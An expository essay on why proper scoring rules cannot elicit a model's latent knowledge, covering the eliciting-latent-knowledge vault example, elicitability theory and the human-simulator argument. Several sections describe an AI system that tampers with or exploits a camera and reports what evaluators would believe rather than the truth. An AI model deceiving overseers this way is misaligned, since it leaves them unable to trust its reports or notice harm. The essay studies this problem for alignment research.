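# Why proper scoring of observable predictions fails to elicit a model's latent knowledge

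## Scoring rules, hidden facts and the vault example

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecast once the outcome is known, and the score can depend only on what the evaluator observes. A model that learns from such scores therefore learns to forecast what the evaluator will observe, and reporting facts the evaluator never observes does not improve its score.

Scoring rules come from weather forecasting and statistics. Brier proposed the quadratic rule in 1950, Good wrote about the logarithmic one in 1952, and meteorologists use such formulas to check forecasts and rank forecasters. AI developers now train models with the same formulas. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem of hidden facts its usual name in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report on how to train a model to tell people what it knows about events that no camera shows. Friedl, Ward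 and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on a model's behaviour cannot by itself guarantee that the model will tell people what it knows about such events.

### How a proper scoring rule works

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow has probability p, and announces the probability q. If it rains she receives S(q, 1), and if it stays dry she receives S(q, 0). Before the day comes she can work out only her expected score, the average of the two payments weighted by her own probabilities:

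p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if announcing q = p gives the forecaster an expected score at least as high as any other announcement would. The rule is strictly proper if every other announcement gives her a lower expected score. They treat scores as rewards, as do the formulas below, so a higher score is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the newer literature treats scores as penalties, so a lower score is better. The two conventions differ only by a minus sign, but this can confuse readers who move between papers.

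The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

S(q, 1) = log q and S(q, 0) = log(1 − q)

The quadratic rule, or Brier score, charges her the squared distance between her forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0:

S(q, 1) = −(1 − q)² and S(q, 0) = −q²

Why does honesty pay under these rules? For the quadratic rule the expected score is −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which rearranges to

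−(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The second term does not contain q, so the forecaster cannot affect it. The first term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so she maximizes her expected score only by announcing p. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is (p − q) / (q(1 − q)), which is positive when q < p and negative when q > p, so the expected score is again highest only at q = p.

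The table shows the expected scores (using natural logarithms) of a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain. It also includes a third rule, the linear rule, under which her score is the probability she gave to what happened.

| Announced chance of rain | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
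| 100% | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

Under the first two rules, she does best by announcing 70%. Under the linear rule, she does best by claiming to be certain, so Gneiting and Raftery reject it despite its intuitive appeal. Some rules are proper but not strictly proper. One gives a score of 1 if the outcome she called more likely happens and 0 if it does not. Her expected score is then 0.7 whether she announces 70% or 90%, so she can't gain by lying but has no reason to be exact.

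The result for the logarithmic score holds for any number of outcomes. Frongillo and Waggoner (2024), in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, prove this in one line. A forecaster who believes p but reports q lowers her expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero only when they are the same. They also point out that scoring rules are the same mathematical object as the loss functions of machine learning.

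Language models are the most important case. In the first phase of its training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training reduces its cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true distribution of words in the corpus, a well-known property that *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) proves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this one process. The theory of proper scoring therefore applies quite directly to these models, but the outcome being scored is text. Where people usually finish a sentence with a popular misconception, the forecast with the best expected score gives that misconception a high probability, whatever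 else the model may have learned about the subject.

### Observable and latent, honest and truthful

The definition of propriety does not specify which outcomes to score. In practice, that depends on what the evaluator can see. An observable is a quantity that the evaluator sees and can therefore use in the score, including the evaluator's own verdict on an answer. A latent fact is hidden from the evaluator, whether or not the model knows it.

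Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The temperature reading is observable, but whether the sun shone is latent because no instrument recorded it. Sunshine affects the temperature, so a good guesser may often get it right. The developers can check answers about temperature against the reading, but they can't check answers about sunshine or write a reward that takes sunshine as an input.

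A model may know such a fact when its evaluators do not, either because it has more data or because it draws better inferences from the same data. Johann Galle had more data than his colleagues when he observed Neptune in September 1846. Astronomers in the 1840s had inferred the planet's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody had knowingly seen it until Galle pointed a telescope at it and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Friedl and colleagues give an example of better inference, in which a drone streams its camera picture and its LiDAR readings (distances measured by laser) to a human operator. The operator receives everything the drone's AI receives, but a person sees the LiDAR readings as an unintelligible cloud of points, while the AI may work out from them the size and shape of everything nearby. Giving people the model's data would therefore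 remove only the first kind of advantage.

Eliciting what a model knows means getting it to be honest, which is to say what it believes. Honesty differs from truthfulness, which is saying what is true. Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly tell him that a player was offside and he gives offside, his call is honest but untruthful. If he believes them but lets the goal stand to please the crowd, he makes the correct call dishonestly. For models that give one answer and no probabilities, Friedl and colleagues define the honest answer as the value that the model itself considers most probable.

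In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately. They tested 30 language models on facts in situations that gave them a reason to lie, then asked about the same facts neutrally and treated consistent neutral answers as the models' beliefs. No model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models were from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are dated, but the finding that accuracy and honesty can vary separately does not depend on them. A more important limit here is that they used only facts with known answers and inferred a model's beliefs from what it said when it was not under pressure.

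### The vault

Christiano and colleagues built their report around the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owners to operate, so an AI system operates it for them. The system's predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People judge whether forecast footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches for the action sequence whose forecast footage people would like most.

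Suppose that one available sequence of actions puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens and then lets a thief take the real diamond. The footage shows a diamond throughout, so a predictor that forecasts this footage earns an excellent score because its forecast is correct. Nothing in the search rules out this sequence, and the search may well favor it. If ordinary guarding gives a 95% chance that the footage shows a diamond, and the picture raises that to 99%, the search will select the sequence with the picture.

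Christiano and colleagues reason that the predictor has latent knowledge of the theft, because it could hardly forecast footage of an undisturbed diamond during a successful robbery unless the tampering figured somewhere in its computation. The footage itself does not show the tampering. They favour adding careful, independent sensors, which would make some of the latent facts observable. But they expect that a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat those sensors too, and they dislike the prospect of continually adding more to guard against the AI that runs the security system. Friedl and colleagues think it unlikely that every fact of interest will ever be observable.

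The alternative is to ask the model directly. Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which shares the predictor's work of figuring out what is going on and learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Someone has to mark the answers during training. Suppose that evaluators mark them by watching the footage, and that in the picture trick the model gives a 1% chance to the diamond being there and a 99% chance to the footage showing it. Under the quadratic rule, a reporter that answers "1%" has an expected score of −0.97, while one that answers "99%" has an expected score of −0.01. Because the rule is strictly proper, it elicits the model's probability that the evaluator will mark the answer "yes". The evaluator's mark can't test the probability we want, which is the model's probability that the diamond is there.

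Training might produce either a direct reporter or a human simulator. A direct reporter (the "direct translator" in the original report) says what the predictor's own picture of the world implies. A human simulator says what the evaluator would conclude from the observations. During the robbery, the direct reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is on its pedestal. In simple cases, where people can tell what happened, both give the same correct answer, so scoring those answers cannot distinguish the two. The test that Ren and colleagues devised might not expose a human simulator either. The answers it gives without pressure already describe the world as the evaluator sees it, and it would count as honest as long as pressure did not change them.

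### Answers that nobody can check

Developers already reward models for the probabilities they state, and this works well where a reliable answer key exists. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to give an answer together with its confidence q that the answer was right. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared distance between q and that result. If the model states its true confidence p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic rule would not work here, because a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, while an answer with an honestly stated 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average. On questions that required combining several passages, some of which the researchers had removed,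 the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.37 under ordinary right-or-wrong rewards to 0.03. Accuracy hardly changed, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% under ordinary rewards.

All of this depends on the answer key, because the reward elicits the model's confidence that its answer matches the key. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) lists several similar schemes, including one that scores the model's confidence in each sentence against a judgement of whether the sentence is correct. If those judgements are wrong in predictable ways, a well-calibrated model will predict the errors too.

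Mathematics and programming have fairly dependable answer keys, because a program can check the answer or run the code. Elsewhere developers use human raters, or models that imitate or replace them, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the resulting scores as proxies for what the developers intend. As tasks approach the limits of expert ability, the evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find mistakes. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) say that one of the key limitations of current training is that annotators and automated rewards fail to express the feedback developers would like to give. Some proposals aim to extend human judgement, for example by splitting a hard task into parts that people can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds it unclear whether these proposals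 work for open-ended research tasks, including AI safety research.

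## What a scoring rule can and cannot extract from a forecaster

The quadratic rule failed in the vault example because the evaluator could score the report only against the footage. Statisticians and economists have worked out which features of a forecaster's beliefs a score can reward her for reporting, and their result covers every possible scoring formula, not just the quadratic rule. It assumes only that the forecaster maximizes her expected score, and nothing about how AI models learn.

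### Properties and the scores that elicit them

A forecaster's belief about an unknown quantity x is a probability distribution. An evaluator often wants just one feature of it, such as its mean or median. Statisticians call such a feature a property. A property is elicitable if there is a score S(r, x), computed from the forecaster's report r and the outcome x, whose expected value under the forecaster's distribution is higher when r is the property's true value for that distribution than for any other r. A score is strictly proper when the property it elicits in this way is the whole distribution.

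Savage identified the scores that elicit the mean in 1971. Osband studied the elicitation of properties in general in unpublished work from 1985, and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham coined the word "elicitable" in 2008. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009; journal version 2011) brought these results together and showed what goes wrong when people ignore them.

He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician who knew the process behind the data forecast the true mean each day, a pessimist always forecast 0.05, and an optimist always forecast 5. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest error relative to the forecast. The statistician knew the most but lost on absolute error because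 it elicits the median, and she reported the mean. A fourth forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median had an absolute error of 0.86.

To elicit the mean, the evaluator can use the quadratic score −(r − x)². If the forecaster's distribution has mean μ, her expected score is

−(r − μ)² − Var(x)

and she does best with r = μ. Her expected score is then minus the variance, a pairing that *Property elicitation on imprecise probabilities* (2025) uses as its standard example. Savage's full family of scores has a simple geometric form. Take any strictly convex curve φ, draw the tangent that touches it at r, and pay the forecaster the height of that tangent at x:

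S(r, x) = φ(r) + φ′(r)(x − r)

A tangent is a straight line, so her expected payment is its height at μ. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so she maximizes her expected payment by reporting μ. With φ(r) = r², the payment is 2rx − r². This is the quadratic score plus x², which does not depend on her report.

Penalizing a forecaster equally for each unit by which her report is too high or too low elicits the median, and unequal penalties elicit other quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that x has a 90% chance of not exceeding. To elicit it, the evaluator sets a penalty of 0.1 for each unit by which the report is too high and 0.9 for each unit by which it is too low. Raising the report slightly then adds 0.1 per unit to the forecaster's penalty if x turns out to be below the report and subtracts 0.9 per unit if x is above it. These two effects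 balance in expectation when x has a 90% chance of being below the report.

The logarithmic and quadratic rules of the previous section elicit the full distribution over any finite set of outcomes, and the evaluator can calculate any property of that distribution from the report. So if a property is not elicitable, she can't get it by asking for it alone, but she may still get it by asking for more information about the distribution.

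### Mixtures, and why the variance fails

Suppose one forecaster is certain that tomorrow's temperature will be 10 degrees, and another is certain that it will be 20. Each forecast has a variance of zero. A third forecaster gives each temperature a 50% chance, so her forecast has a mean of 15 and a variance of 25.

No score elicits the variance, a result that *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) describes as well known. If one did, the forecaster who is certain of 10 degrees would do better by reporting 0 than by reporting 25, and so would the forecaster who is certain of 20. The undecided forecaster's expected score for any report is the average of what the other two would get for it, so she too would do better by reporting 0 than by reporting 25, her actual variance.

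The argument works for any property. If an elicitable property has the same value for two distributions, it must also have that value for every mixture of them. This means the property must have convex level sets, where a level set is all the distributions for which the property has a given value. Osband found this test, and according to Frongillo and Waggoner it has been the main tool for showing that properties are not elicitable.

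The variance is easy to rescue. The evaluator asks for two numbers, the mean m and the average square s, and pays

−(m − x)² − (s − x²)²

Both numbers are means, of x and x² respectively, so the forecaster does best by reporting each truthfully. The undecided forecaster reports m = 15 and s = (100 + 400)/2 = 250. The evaluator then calculates a variance of 250 − 15² = 25.

Bank regulators faced a harder version of this problem. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, and regulators use it to decide how much capital banks must hold. Gneiting proved that no score elicits expected shortfall on its own, so it was unclear how to compare two banks' forecasts. In 2016 Fissler and Ziegel proved that a score can elicit expected shortfall together with the quantile that marks where the worst cases begin. As Frongillo and Waggoner explain, regulators can therefore check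 these forecasts against actual losses.

### The most probable value

Eliciting the mode, or most probable value, works differently for discrete and continuous quantities. If there are finitely many possible answers, the evaluator can score the right answer 1 and any other 0. Suppose a forecaster gives three answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Her expected score for naming each answer equals its probability, so she names the first. This zero-one score is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward used to train models. Friedl and colleagues count the most probable answer as the honest one, so the reward elicits honest single answers in their sense, as long as the evaluator can see which answer is right.

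For a continuous quantity, such as an exact temperature, any single value has probability zero, so the zero-one score is useless. In 2014 Heinrich proved that no other score elicits the mode if the forecaster's belief may be any distribution with a density. Researchers had widely expected this, but they could not prove it with the mixture test because the mode passes that test. If two densities peak at the same point, so does any mixture of them. Heinrich's proof relied on densities with a very tall spike that holds hardly any probability, so one could draw many samples without landing near the mode. Real data seldom look like that. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, therefore asked whether the mode becomes elicitable if densities must be continuous and have only one peak.

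No scoring rule can elicit the mode of every density with a single peak. Suppose two densities are nearly flat between 0 and 10, one with a slight bump at 3 and the other with a slight bump at 7. A score that elicits the mode must give the report 3 a better expected score than 7 under the first density, and a worse one under the second, however slight the bumps. As the bumps shrink, both densities approach the same flat one, so the two reports must have equal expected scores under the flat density. By repeating this argument over other intervals, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler show that the score cannot depend on the report, except on outcomes with probability zero.

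Asking for several numbers works for the variance but does not help much with the mode. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, prove that for smooth densities no finite list of the usual well-behaved properties is enough to calculate the mode. An evaluator can approximate the mode by scoring a report 1 if the outcome falls within 0.1 of it and 0 otherwise. According to Gneiting, this elicits the midpoint of the interval of length 0.2 that holds the most probability, and narrower intervals bring the midpoint closer to the mode.

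None of this prevents an evaluator from asking whether a diamond is on its pedestal. That question has two possible answers, and both the quadratic rule and the zero-one score work well for it if the evaluator can look at the pedestal.

### Two forecasters who agree about the footage

Now suppose that the evaluator sees only x, whether the footage shows the diamond, and wants to know about y, whether the diamond is there. The forecaster has a joint belief P(x, y) about both. Her expected score for a report r is

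Σ P(x, y) · S(r, x), summed over all x and y

The score does not contain y, so for each value of x we can add up the probabilities over y. They come to P(x), the forecaster's overall probability for that observation, which leaves

Σ P(x) · S(r, x), summed over all x

A forecaster's belief about y affects the expected score of a report only through P(x). If two forecasters have the same P(x), every report has the same expected score for both, so the same reports are best for both.

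One such forecaster thinks the vault is working normally, and another thinks a thief has probably put a picture in front of the camera.

| | Trusting forecaster | Suspicious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Footage shows the diamond, diamond there | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Footage shows the diamond, diamond gone | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Footage shows no diamond, diamond there | 0 | 0 |
| Footage shows no diamond, diamond gone | 0.10 | 0.10 |
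| **Total for "the footage shows the diamond"** | **0.90** | **0.90** |
| **Total for "the diamond is there"** | **0.89** | **0.10** |

The evaluator asks each forecaster for the probability that the diamond is there and scores the answer against the footage with the quadratic rule (the Brier score). For a report r, both forecasters expect a score of −(r − 0.90)² − 0.09, so both do best by reporting 0.90, which gives −0.09. If the suspicious forecaster reports her real probability of 0.10, she expects −0.73. The trusting forecaster also loses by being honest, but only 0.0001, because her real probability is so close to 0.90.

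No other formula can separate the two forecasters. It would have to make one report strictly best for the trusting forecaster and a different one strictly best for the suspicious forecaster. But each report has the same expected score for both of them, so a report that is strictly best for one is also strictly best for the other. Asking for more detail doesn't help either. The evaluator could ask for all four probabilities in the table, but she can still pay only according to the footage, and each forecaster would expect the same payment for reporting the other's column as for reporting her own.

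In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) prove the general result for latent quantities and observations of almost any kind. In their model, a principal pays an analyst based on his report and some trusted data. She can elicit a piece of information about his beliefs if and only if it can be worked out from his probabilities for the data. She can elicit all of those probabilities with a single payment scheme, in which she picks at random one of a long list of events that the data might show and pays him the Brier score for that event. Since he doesn't know which event she will pick, he does best by reporting his true probability for every event on the list.

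Under the theorem, a score need not reward lying about latent facts. A flat fee, for example, pays the same for every report, so it gives the forecaster no reason to lie but also no reason to tell the truth. Where a score strictly favors the truth, Azrieli and colleagues point out, the principal can multiply the payments until they outweigh any interest the forecaster has in distorting the report. In the case of the two forecasters, the difference in payment is zero, so multiplying it has no effect. Any outside consideration, however small, can then determine which of the tied reports the forecaster gives.

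The main example is a drug company that has tested a new drug and a regulator that wants to know what the company learned. The latent quantity is the fraction of people for whom the drug works. The regulator can try the drug on only one patient. Suppose one company is sure that the drug works for exactly half the population, while another thinks it equally likely that it works for everyone or for no one. Both give the patient a 50% chance of responding, so the regulator cannot tell them apart with any payment based on that patient's response. With two patients, the confident company gives a 25% chance that both respond, and the uncertain one gives 50%. The regulator can then elicit the variance of the company's belief as well as its mean. It cannot elicit the median with any finite number of patients, even though the median of an observable quantity is one of the easiest properties to elicit.

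### When the evaluator knows how the sensor errs

Sometimes an evaluator can learn everything a forecaster believes about a quantity nobody will ever see. Azrieli and colleagues illustrate this with the wartime problem of estimating how many tanks an enemy has from the serial numbers on captured ones. The tanks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each is equally likely to be captured. The evaluator will see one serial number.

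Suppose the forecaster thinks there are either two tanks or four, with equal probability. The evaluator uses an ordinary scoring rule to elicit her probabilities for the serial number of the captured tank, which are 0.375 each for numbers 1 and 2 and 0.125 each for numbers 3 and 4. Number 2 can turn up in either case, but number 3 can turn up only if there are four tanks, so the drop from 0.375 to 0.125 must come from the possibility of exactly two. If there are two tanks, each number has a chance of one half, so the drop is half the probability of two tanks. That probability is therefore 2 × (0.375 − 0.125) = 0.5. The same calculation gives 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 for four tanks and zero for one or three. The number of tanks never appears in the score, but the evaluator can recover her belief about it because both parties know how it determines the chance of each serial number.

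A camera with known error rates works in the same way. Suppose that the footage shows the diamond 90% of the time when it is there and, because of old frames left in the system, 20% of the time when it is gone. Write p(x) for the forecaster's probability that the footage will show the diamond and p(y) for her probability that the diamond is there. Then

p(x) = 0.9 · p(y) + 0.2 · (1 − p(y)) = 0.2 + 0.7 · p(y)

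The evaluator elicits p(x), subtracts 0.2 and divides by 0.7, so a forecast of 0.76 for the footage implies a probability of 0.80 for the diamond. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because once the error rates are fixed, two forecasters who disagree about the diamond must also disagree about the footage.

The evaluator can also build the correction into the score and ask about the diamond directly. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to do this for any strictly proper rule S. Let a be the chance that the footage misses a diamond that is there (here 0.1), and b the chance that it shows one that is gone (here 0.2). The forecaster reports r, her probability that the diamond is there, and receives

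- [(1 − b) · S(r, 1) − a · S(r, 0)] / (1 − a − b) if the footage shows the diamond
- [(1 − a) · S(r, 0) − b · S(r, 1)] / (1 − a − b) if it does not

If the evaluator could see the pedestal, the quadratic rule would give a report of 0.80 a score of −0.04 if the diamond was there and −0.64 if it was gone. Going by the footage, she instead gives a score of about 0.046 if it shows the diamond and −0.811 if it doesn't. When the diamond is there, the footage shows it 90% of the time, so the forecaster's average score is 0.9 × 0.046 − 0.1 × 0.811, or −0.04. When the diamond is gone, the footage still shows it 20% of the time, so the average is 0.2 × 0.046 − 0.8 × 0.811, or −0.64. *Replication Markets* (2020) states the guarantee that the expected surrogate score equals the Brier score against the true outcome. Some later methods estimate the error rates from other forecasters' reports, but here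 the evaluator has to know them already.

Noise therefore harms measurement more than incentives. An evaluator who watches this footage will sometimes be wrong about the diamond, but she can still elicit the forecaster's belief about it as fully as if the camera were perfect. Azrieli and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the table of error rates has full rank. With two outcomes, full rank means that the footage's probability of showing the diamond depends on whether the diamond is there. The payments do have to be larger, because the corrected scores vary more than the originals, and the variation grows as a + b approaches 1.

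### What tampering does to the correction

Now let the thief put up his picture, and suppose that the footage then shows a diamond 90% of the time whether or not it is there. The equation becomes

p(x) = 0.9 · p(y) + 0.9 · (1 − p(y)) = 0.9

A forecaster who is sure that the diamond is safe and one who is sure that it is gone both forecast 0.9, so their beliefs can't be recovered from their forecasts. The corrected score can't be computed either, because the error rates sum to a + b = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 and the formula divides by zero. Liu and Chen prove that the observation is independent of the truth exactly when the two error rates add up to 1.

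Weaker tampering still allows the inversion but makes it more sensitive to forecast errors. If the picture raises the chance that the footage shows a diamond when the real one is gone from 20% to only 80%, then p(x) = 0.8 + 0.1 · p(y). An error of 0.01 in the forecast of the footage then becomes an error of 0.10 in the inferred probability of the diamond, compared with about 0.014 for the untouched camera. Stronger tampering can be less of a problem. If the picture makes the footage always show a diamond when the real one is gone, then p(x) = 1 − 0.1 · p(y), and an evaluator who knew this could infer from a forecast of p(x) = 1 that the diamond had been stolen.

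But an evaluator who knew this would already know about the picture. In the vault example she doesn't, so she keeps using the old error rates. The forecaster, who does know, gives a probability of 0.90 that the footage will show the diamond. The evaluator subtracts 0.2, divides by 0.7 and concludes that the forecaster is 100% sure the diamond is there. The corrected score fails in the same way. The footage now shows the diamond 90% of the time whether or not it is there, so the forecaster's expected payment is what it would be under the original rule if the diamond were certainly there. Her best report is therefore 100%, whatever she believes.

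Partial suspicion also causes trouble. Suppose the forecaster thinks that, if the diamond is gone, someone has tampered with the camera with probability t. The chance that the footage shows an absent diamond is then 0.2 + 0.7t. The evaluator elicits only p(x), which now depends on two unknowns. A forecast of 0.76 fits all of the following beliefs.

| Chance of tampering if the diamond is gone | Chance that the footage shows an absent diamond | Probability that the diamond is there |
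|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0 |

Azrieli and colleagues assume that the statistical model linking the latent quantity to the data is fixed and correct. This is reasonable for a clinical trial that the regulator runs herself. In the vault, however, the AI knows how the footage relates to the diamond, and the owners do not. To correct for the sensor's errors, the owners would need that knowledge before they question the AI.

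### Checking a few answers at random

Developers who mark only a sample of a model's answers rely on another way to get more out of a small amount of trusted data. Azrieli and colleagues consider an analyst who has a belief about the correct yes-or-no label for every item in a large collection. After he reports, the principal draws one item at random and sees its label. That label gives her almost no information about the collection, but it is enough to elicit his probability for every item, since she might draw any of them.

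The proof requires that every question in the collection could be drawn. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 questions and will check one of them, but 100 concern robberies in which the camera was fooled, and she cannot find out the answers to those. The forecaster's expected score is then an average over the other 900. If two forecasters agree about the 900 but disagree about all of the 100, the same reports maximize both of their expected scores, and this would still be true if she checked all 900 instead of one. Something other than the score must determine what a forecaster or a trained model says about the remaining 100.

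## The argument that training selects a human simulator

Christiano and colleagues argue that training a reporter on ordinary days in the vault could produce a human simulator. Developers might train it this way because they can check its answers about an ordinary day, but not its answers about a robbery that fools the camera. They would hope that it answers honestly about the robbery too.

The argument depends on how the reporter learns, which the theory of scoring rules leaves out. A trained reporter need not work out which report would score best. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, changes the reporter in small steps so that its answers to the training questions score better. The result depends on which reporters score well on those questions and how they answer other questions.

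### Training on easy questions

To get questions with reliable answers, Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI operate the vault. Its plans are simple enough that people can tell what happened from the footage and the list of actions. The AI may even tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. People answer questions about these episodes, and the developers train the reporter to give the same answers.

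The three researchers say it seems plausible at first that this would work. The predictor already has to understand the situation to forecast the footage, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that understanding into human language.

Christiano had described the same hope in an earlier essay, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. His example was an AI that buys a stock because it has inferred from executives' recent talks that a merger is coming. If there is a simple way to put the AI's inferences into words, training it on easy questions may teach it to do so. Seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers had given him the impression that many of those optimistic about AI safety expect smart enough models to generalize in roughly this way. But he thought predicting how a person would answer was also a natural thing for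 a model to learn.

### Two networks of causes

To see how the plan could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net consists of a diagram with arrows from each variable to those that depend directly on it, and the probability of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. A variable can be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as narrow as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the footage so far and the planned actions, calculates the joint probabilities of the other variables, and uses them to forecast the remaining footage.

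Suppose the planned actions would help a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the predictor arrives at three possibilities.

| What happens | Probability | Diamond there? | Footage shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture stays up and the thief takes the diamond | 0.92 | No | A diamond |
| The picture slips and the thief takes the diamond | 0.03 | No | An empty pedestal |
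| The picture never goes up and the thief leaves with nothing | 0.05 | Yes | A diamond |

The predictor gives a 97% chance that the footage will show a diamond and a 5% chance that the diamond will be there.

The people who answer the training questions have their own Bayes net, with different and coarser variables. They see the list of actions and the footage from before and after, and infer the rest. If the actions are thousands of motor commands they can't interpret, they will conclude that the diamond is there whenever the footage shows it.

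The direct reporter translates the predictor's variables into the variables people use. People might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, which records what is at that point. The direct reporter goes through the points, finds the diamond, and picks the value that covers its position. It then uses the people's variables to answer, and here it gives a 5% chance that the diamond is in the vault. Christiano and colleagues have no general recipe for such translations, so they rely on cases like this one, where the correct translation is clear.

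The human simulator uses much less of the predictor's work. It takes the footage so far, the actions and the forecast footage, and works out what people would conclude from them. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a formula for how an idealized person answers a question q after observing ω:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here s is a possible course of events in the person's model of the world, and O(s) is what the person would observe if s happened. The person keeps only those s that fit the observations, weights them by their probabilities, and answers from the result. The human simulator runs this procedure on forecast footage. It fills in the variables in people's model of the world with what they would believe, while the direct reporter fills them in with what they should believe.

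Christiano and colleagues also work out the difference for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Their predictor models every cell, while people see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. People infer from changes in these totals that there are objects, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally. The direct reporter calculates the probability that such an object is at a given place by adding up the probabilities of all the histories in which the matching pattern of cells is there. The human simulator extracts the totals from each history, works out what a person would infer from them, and averages the results. The direct reporter therefore needs a dictionary that matches objects to cell patterns, and the human simulator needs people's whole theory of how objects behave. Which program is more complicated depends on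 the world and on how the predictor models it.

### A label is an observation

The developers can score the reporter only against a label, the answer a person gave after watching the footage. Like the footage, the label is an observable, because the developers have a record of whether the person pressed "there" or "gone". A strictly proper rule therefore elicits the probability that the person will press "there".

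Christiano and colleagues reach the same conclusion without using scoring rules. People produced the labels by watching videos, so simulating those people is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

The same argument applies when another model does the labeling, which is why Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator." Rewarding answers that people approve of, instead of answers that match their own, doesn't help either, because their approval then becomes the observation to predict. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* argues more generally that a model could learn to game whatever loss function the developers choose.

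### When every label is right

If every label in the training set is correct, the direct reporter and the human simulator have the same loss under every scoring rule, because they agree whenever people can tell what happened. Adding more easy questions doesn't change this. In the picture trick, the direct reporter would answer 5% and the human simulator 97%, but the training set contains no episodes like it.

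Any finite training set fits many different functions, most of them silly. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They don't worry about it, because realistic training methods favor simpler functions and would probably rule it out. The human simulator is a more serious problem because it follows the same rule that produced the labels, with no arbitrary exceptions.

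The human simulator might be easy to learn for two reasons. The predictor may already contain a model of human behavior that the reporter could reuse. Even if it doesn't, simulating people could be easier than translating from the predictor's network, because the difficulty of simulating a person's reasoning depends on the person, while translation can get harder without limit as the network grows. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the second possibility because it requires fewer assumptions. There is also an argument for the direct reporter. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, and looking up the answer may be easier than simulating a person from scratch.

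They conclude that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a popular account of the report (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), says that the machine will decide for inscrutable reasons or flip a coin. The odds need not be even, because they depend on the network's design, the training method and how the predictor models the world. Nearly all training runs might produce direct reporters, or nearly none, and the two losses would still be equal. Equal loss does rule out a guarantee based on the score alone, a point Friedl and colleagues later made precise in their impossibility theorem.

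### When people make predictable mistakes

Now suppose that the picture trick does appear in the training set, and the people who label it are fooled. They press "there" whenever the footage shows a diamond, which has a probability of 0.97. Under the logarithmic rule, a reporter that gives the diamond a probability r of being there has an expected score of

0.97 · log r + 0.03 · log(1 − r)

The direct reporter outputs 0.05, for an expected score of 0.97 × (−3.00) + 0.03 × (−0.05), or about −2.91. The human simulator outputs 0.97, for an expected score of 0.97 × (−0.03) + 0.03 × (−3.51), or about −0.13. If the developers could look at the pedestal, the direct reporter would score higher.

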